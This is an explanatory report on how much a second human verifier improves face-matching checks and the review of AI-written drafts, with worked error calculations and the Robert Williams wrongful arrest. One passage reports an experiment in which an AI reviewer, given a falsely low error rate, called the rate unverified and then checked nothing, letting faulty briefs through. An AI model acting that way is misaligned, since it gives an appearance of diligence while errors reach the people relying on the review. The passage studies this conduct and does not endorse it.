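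Experience doesn't seem to make officers much better at matching faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* found high error rates among trained officers in three tests, and those with more years of service were no more accurate. In one test, officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. According to the paper, officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

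Training courses lasting hours or days improve performance by about 6% at best, and sometimes not at all, while individual accuracy ranges from near chance to almost perfect. A training certificate is therefore weak evidence that someone can do the job, so an organisation that wants competent verifiers should test people before choosing them.

Matches proposed by software are probably harder to judge than ordinary test pairs. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a target face in lists of similar faces that an algorithm had picked from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult targets. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Part of the difficulty came from having to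 compare several faces at once.

### What a second person adds

In *Unfamiliar face matching* (2015), Dowsett and Burton had people match faces alone, then in pairs, then alone again. Pairs were more accurate than individuals, and the weaker partner stayed more accurate when working alone again. But the partners worked together, whereas Article 14(5) calls for separate verification.

In *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification*, Jeckeln and colleagues (2018) compared pairs who discussed each decision with pairs who worked alone and had their certainty ratings averaged. Both kinds of pair were more accurate than individuals, and discussion brought no extra benefit. Keeping verifiers apart therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

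Some of the gain may come just from looking again. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* found that combining several decisions by the same person also improved accuracy.

Article 14(5), however, requires both people to confirm the match rather than averaging their opinions, so either can veto it. Suppose the system proposes 100 true matches and 100 false ones, and each verifier judges 75% of each kind correctly. In the last row, the second verifier copies the first one's verdict half the time, which nuclear risk analysts would call high dependence.

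| Who must confirm | False matches confirmed, out of 100 | True matches confirmed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 25 | 75 |
| Two people whose errors are unrelated | 6 | 56 |
| Two people with high dependence | 16 | 66 |

Two independent verifiers stop three quarters of the false matches that one person would have let through, but they also reject 44 of the 100 true ones. This trade-off is reasonable when a false match means accusing an innocent person. It is less attractive when a missed match means that a dangerous person goes unidentified, which may be another reason for the police exemption.

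A person and an algorithm together can compare faces more accurately than two people. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) tested people and software on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The score was the chance that a person or algorithm rated a randomly chosen matching pair as more similar than a non-matching one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for forensic facial examiners, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. Combining one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's raised the median to 1.0, higher than combining two examiners' ratings.

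A team with a perfect score on 20 pairs could still make mistakes. More importantly for Article 14(5), the examiners rated the faces without seeing the algorithm's scores, and the researchers combined the ratings and scores afterwards. A verifier at the football ground, by contrast, starts from a match the software has already proposed.

### When both verifiers have seen the proposed match

In three experiments, Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed participants pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Most labels were right, but participants became less accurate when the label was wrong.

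Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found a likely reason. Volunteers who saw a label told matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones as well as those who saw none, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. But a "same person" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match. The effect was the same whether they were told the label came from a computer or a person, which suggests that seeing a colleague's verdict can sway the second verifier as much as seeing the system's.

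The software can still make people more accurate overall. In the five experiments in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023), people were more accurate when they saw the decisions of a system that was right more than 90% of the time. But they did worse than the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes. They missed mistakes even on pairs that most people judge correctly without help.

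These experiments show why two verifiers are likely to share an error, but not how often they would, because they tested one verifier at a time. If both verifiers see the label "match", both become more willing to accept the pair, even if they never learn each other's verdict. If the label raised each person's miss rate from 25% to 50% in the example above, two people whose lapses are otherwise unrelated would confirm 25 of the 100 false matches, the same number as one person who hadn't seen the label.

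Both verifiers can also make the same mistake because the faces are alike. A search of a large database tends to turn up close resemblances, as it did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint. Both verifiers then compare the same two pictures, one of which may be a blurred still from a camera. An innocent lookalike would still look similar if the label were hidden.

A supplier can reduce the first problem by hiding each verifier's answer from the other and mixing proposed matches with known non-matches, as the FBI considered doing for fingerprints. Addressing the second requires evidence other than the face, such as the name on a spectator's identity card. The wording of Article 14(5) may make that evidence harder to get, because stopping a spectator to ask for identification could itself count as acting on the match.

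### The arrest of Robert Williams

*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Kashmir Hill, The New York Times, 2020) describes a Detroit case in which several people endorsed the same false match. In 2018 a camera filmed a man stealing watches worth $3,800 from a shop. An image examiner with the Michigan State Police compared a still from the video with 49 million photographs. The results included Robert Williams's driving licence photo, which she sent to the Detroit police. She warned in her report, in capital letters, that it was only a lead and not grounds for arrest.

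The police put Williams's photo in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft in person, and she picked Williams. Officers arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When he held the still next to his face during questioning, the detectives could see that he wasn't the man in it.

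The contractor's choice was less independent of the search than it appeared. Much like a second verifier, she was comparing a face from the video with a photograph the search had found. If only one stranger in a million looked enough like the thief to fool her, a collection of 49 million photographs would contain about 49 such faces, and the search would tend to rank them near the top. The police presumably had not used the search to choose the other five photographs, so Williams was likely to stand out even if nobody hinted at the answer.

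Williams later worked out that he had been driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from the car. The police could have checked where he was without relying on anyone's judgement of his face. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

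## What a second human reviewer adds to an AI draft: evidence and a worked calculation

The most direct test of a second human reviewer would be to plant errors in AI-generated text, have some people check it alone and others in pairs, and count the errors left. We know of no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, note that there is little research even on how individuals check AI output in everyday use. About three quarters of the Americans who answered their question on checking said they did it at least sometimes, but a survey can't measure how many errors they find.

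The closest evidence comes from experiments in which each person worked alone to check AI output. These experiments measured how often one reviewer missed errors, but we have to estimate what a second would catch.

### How many AI errors one reviewer catches

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not handle the errors properly, a miss rate of 65% to 75%. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, so others must have edited a draft and left the error in. If two such doctors had checked each reply separately and their misses were unrelated, both would have missed 42% to 56% of the errors.

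In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how well experts check an AI judge. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers had made 26 of the AI's scores wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not say they had altered any scores.

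The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. They changed their own rating in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more often than when the AI was right (17%). The experts had scored each video before seeing the AI's opinion, so keeping their own score was often the right response when the AI was wrong. In an office, though, the reviewer usually edits the AI's text, so a reviewer who has doubts but changes nothing lets the error through.

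*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes closest to testing several reviewers on the same AI draft. Six doctors each wrote emergency department discharge notes from the same drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Any two of the six would have included someone who caught it, but one error isn't enough to estimate a conditional miss rate. The doctors also worked separately, so the result doesn't show whether they would have been less careful if they had expected a colleague to check their work.

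Someone who works with an AI might check more carefully because they feel more responsible for the result. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people were told about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with a loan. Participants rated one human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague. In some versions, they imagined being the person they rated.

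This result is barely relevant to error detection, because participants weren't checking anything, only assigning blame for a mistake they already knew about. A lone reviewer of an AI draft may take more care because of how people assign blame, and adding a colleague may weaken that effect, but these studies didn't test that. The doctors in Biro's study had no colleague to rely on and still missed most of the errors.

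### How trust in a draft reduces checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out a simple model of how long someone should check an AI draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it in *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before.

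The reviewer weighs the time spent checking against the time a missed error would take to fix. In Lijo's example, an error takes 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and 600 minutes if the reviewer misses it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 10% do, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes, after which 0.85% still contain an error. A somewhat better AI doesn't lower that remaining 0.85%, because the reviewer then spends less time checking.

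Now suppose the reviewer thinks that 1% of drafts contain an error when the true figure is 10%. They therefore check each draft for less than a minute, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. This saves time on checking, but later repairs take so long that the average loss is 33.5 minutes a draft.

The model covers one reviewer, but it implies that if the first has judged the error rate correctly, a second who searches in the same way has no reason to check. In that case, 0.85% of the drafts that reach the second reviewer contain an error, which is the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile. A second reviewer is worth having if the first checked too little or if the second can find errors that the first can't.

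Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer rather than a human one. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. A planted error appeared in 30% of the briefs. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer lines and let through three quarters of the faulty briefs, or 22.5% of all briefs.

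The AI reviewer corrected every error exposed by a line it looked up, so it missed errors only when it didn't look. A warning to treat the claimed error rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the claim unverified and then checked nothing. People may instead look and still miss the error, as students in the circuit-board experiment seem to have done. Lijo's instructions also gave the AI the cost of each lookup and each missed error, so the test partly measured whether it could follow that arithmetic.

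### What a different kind of reviewer adds

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied how far human and AI reviewers notice the same things. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals' human reviewers and three AI systems had written the criticisms. On average, a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that the first had raised, and one AI reviewer raised 27.1% of them.

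This small overlap may overstate how much a second reviewer adds. People who review a scientific paper choose what to mention, so a reviewer who doesn't raise a point may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. It's more informative that 26% of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing from the human reviewers, and that the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Overall, between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' points were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

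A second AI reviewer may add less to a first AI's review than a second human adds to a first human's. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism by one AI system with each criticism by another, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI systems could make at most five points each, which left fewer pairs and made each shared point a larger percentage of them.

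Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Because the errors were known, the gain from adding reviewers is easier to measure. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when an office combines several reviewers' findings.

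AI can also find errors in work that people have already reviewed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, though most were minor. The checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had planted, so it would be a poor replacement for human review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of committee members at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that added AI reviews. Of those surveyed, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

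One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one admitted not knowing enough biology to judge it. The AI flagged the error. Adding one biologist would probably have helped more than adding a thirteenth teacher who didn't know the biology.

### Errors that two people are likely to miss together

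The conditional miss rate may be high for AI drafts because they read well, contain few errors, and often leave things out. Some evidence supports each reason, but none of it comes from measuring two people on the same text.

A person who is unsure of a fact may write a clumsy or vague sentence, which prompts a reviewer to look closer. AI text can read just as smoothly where it is wrong, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes it as often indistinguishable from an expert's writing. One AI summary of a patient's records, reported in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, changed a moderate narrowing of a heart valve to a severe one. Either word reads naturally, so two doctors who judge the summary by how it reads will both accept it. A researcher who studied AI replies to patients told Patient Care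 Online (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". In Biro's study, three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Human review seems to work better when mistakes are more obvious. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in health care, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, which is easy to spot. But the studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

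Invented statements are also rare. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation that found them in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The low-prevalence effect may therefore make them easy to miss, especially for a second reviewer. If one draft in 50 contains an invented statement and the first reviewer removes five out of six, the second will see one in every 300 drafts. The main evidence for the effect comes from visual searches, so its size for written drafts is uncertain.

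Omissions are more common than inventions and probably harder to catch, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a study of 100 AI clinical summaries that found inventions in two and omissions in 25. In Litvak's experiment, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. If the 11 systems with published scores had missed errors independently, multiplying their miss rates would predict that all of them would miss the same error about 0.02 times in 100.

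People may share these blind spots with the AI. Six of the 50 emergency department drafts left out an item. When the six doctors wrote notes for the same patients without AI, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item. The researchers concluded that the missing items probably weren't critical to safety. But a doctor who would leave out an item is also unlikely to notice that it's missing from a draft, and so is a colleague with the same habits.

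### A draft with ten errors

Suppose an AI draft contains ten errors and one reviewer working alone catches 60% of them. The table compares ways of using up to twice that reviewer's time. The figures are averages over many drafts and assume that nobody adds new mistakes.

| Arrangement | Errors left, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4.0 |
| Two blind reviewers at full effort | 1.6 |
| Two blind reviewers who each catch a quarter fewer errors | 3.0 |
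| A relaxed first reviewer, then one who catches a fifth of the rest | 4.4 |
| One reviewer with twice the time | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Two reviewers with different checks | 1.6 to 2.4 |

Two blind reviewers at full effort each miss 40% of errors, so together they miss 16% if their lapses are unrelated. In one of the Berlin experiments, people who shared a task caught a quarter fewer errors. If the same happens here, each reviewer catches 45% instead of 60%, and the pair misses 55% of 55%, or about 30%. The second reviewer still removes about one extra error for every ten in the draft, instead of 2.4. By the break-even formula, each person's catch rate would have to fall to about 37% before the pair did no better than one reviewer at full effort.

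In the fourth row, the first reviewer also catches 45% of the errors, because a colleague will check afterwards. That leaves 5.5 errors. The second reviewer trusts the first and finds only a fifth of these, much like the second nurse in the less experienced pairs of the Macquarie trial. The document goes out with 4.4 errors, more than if one person had reviewed it alone. For the pair to do better than a lone reviewer, the second would have to find more than 27% of the errors the first missed.

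Under Lijo's formula, a reviewer who gets twice the time leaves 1.6 errors, the same as two blind reviewers, and has no colleague to rely on. But the formula assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually recognise every error. Suppose two of the ten errors come from an outdated tax rate that the reviewer believes is current. The reviewer's 60% then means catching six of the other eight. Doubling the time leaves 2.5 errors, made up of half an error from those eight and the two wrong tax figures.

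A colleague who also believes the outdated rate would catch no more errors than the first reviewer would with extra time. One who knows the current rate, and catches 60% of errors of every kind, would bring the total down to 1.6. Adding a second reviewer is therefore better than extending the first review mainly when the second reviewer knows something the first doesn't. A second reviewer may also help because few people read as well in their second hour as in their first.

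The office could also give the two reviewers different checks. One might compare every figure and citation with its source, while the other lists what the document should contain before reading the draft, then looks for omissions and weak arguments. If each check covers half the errors, a reviewer who spends all their time on one check has twice as long per error as someone checking everything. Under Lijo's formula, this again leaves 1.6 errors. Neither reviewer duplicates the other's work, which removes one cause of social loafing, and the office can choose each reviewer for what they know. But nobody will look for errors that neither check covers. If one of the ten is such an error, 2.4 remain.

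Evidence for dividing the work this way is limited. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested an AI research system in which people approved the research question, then the method, then publication. Ordinary code handled the data and statistics. Critical failures occurred in 16% of runs, compared with 72% when AI did everything. But the comparison system had no human review, so the experiment doesn't show that three different checks are better than three similar ones. Some of the improvement also seems to have come from the code.

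Studies of what AI leaves out can help an office write the lists. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI-written notes most often omitted patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients described, and recommends that reviewers concentrate on these. A reviewer told to look for social circumstances is more likely to notice that they are missing than one told to check that the note is complete.

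### How an office can measure its own reviewers

An office can replace the assumed 60% with its own figure by planting errors in ordinary AI drafts. Someone who won't take part in the review inserts wrong figures and false citations and deletes some necessary points. They keep a list of the changes and make sure that none of these copies goes out. The office then randomly assigns each draft either to one reviewer who knows that nobody else will check it or to the usual two-person review. For each process, it counts the planted errors that remain at the end and any new mistakes the reviewers introduced.

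An office running this test would need about 50 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 84%, as with two blind reviewers at full effort. It would need about 350 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, as when both reviewers slacken. It would need even more if a few people did all the reviewing.

The planted errors also have to be realistic. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI systems quickly found the errors, and the harder set relied partly on deletions. Lijo cites evidence that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. Planting many errors in each draft would inflate their results further, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

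For real errors, whose number nobody knows, the office can use the overlap between two blind reviewers' findings. The mathematician George Pólya published this method in 1976, using two proofreaders. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If they found two thirds of all the errors too, the total is

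12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15.

Together the reviewers found 14 different errors, so the estimate is that one remains.

This method assumes that an error one reviewer finds is no easier for the other to find than any other error. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. If the draft contains five more errors that both reviewers will miss because they hold the same false belief, their lists will not change. The estimate will still be 15 when the true total is 20, and the document will go out with six errors instead of one.

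Differences in how hard errors are to find are enough alone to make the estimate too low. Suppose a draft has ten easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and 8.5 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 14, but there are 20. Most of the shared errors are easy ones, so the formula overestimates the proportion of all errors that each reviewer catches.

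Small numbers also make the estimate unreliable. With 7 shared errors instead of 8, the estimate is about two errors remaining, and with 9 it is close to zero. A false alarm on one list raises the estimated total, so the office should confirm that each reported error is real. If the second reviewer has seen the first one's list, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low. The method also doesn't suit reviewers who check for different things, since they will share few errors however thorough they are.

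Planted errors can show how far to trust the estimate. If each reviewer misses 40% of them and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about 16%. If both miss 28%, the second reviewer missed 70% of the errors the first missed, and the pair is probably leaving more real errors than the formula predicts.
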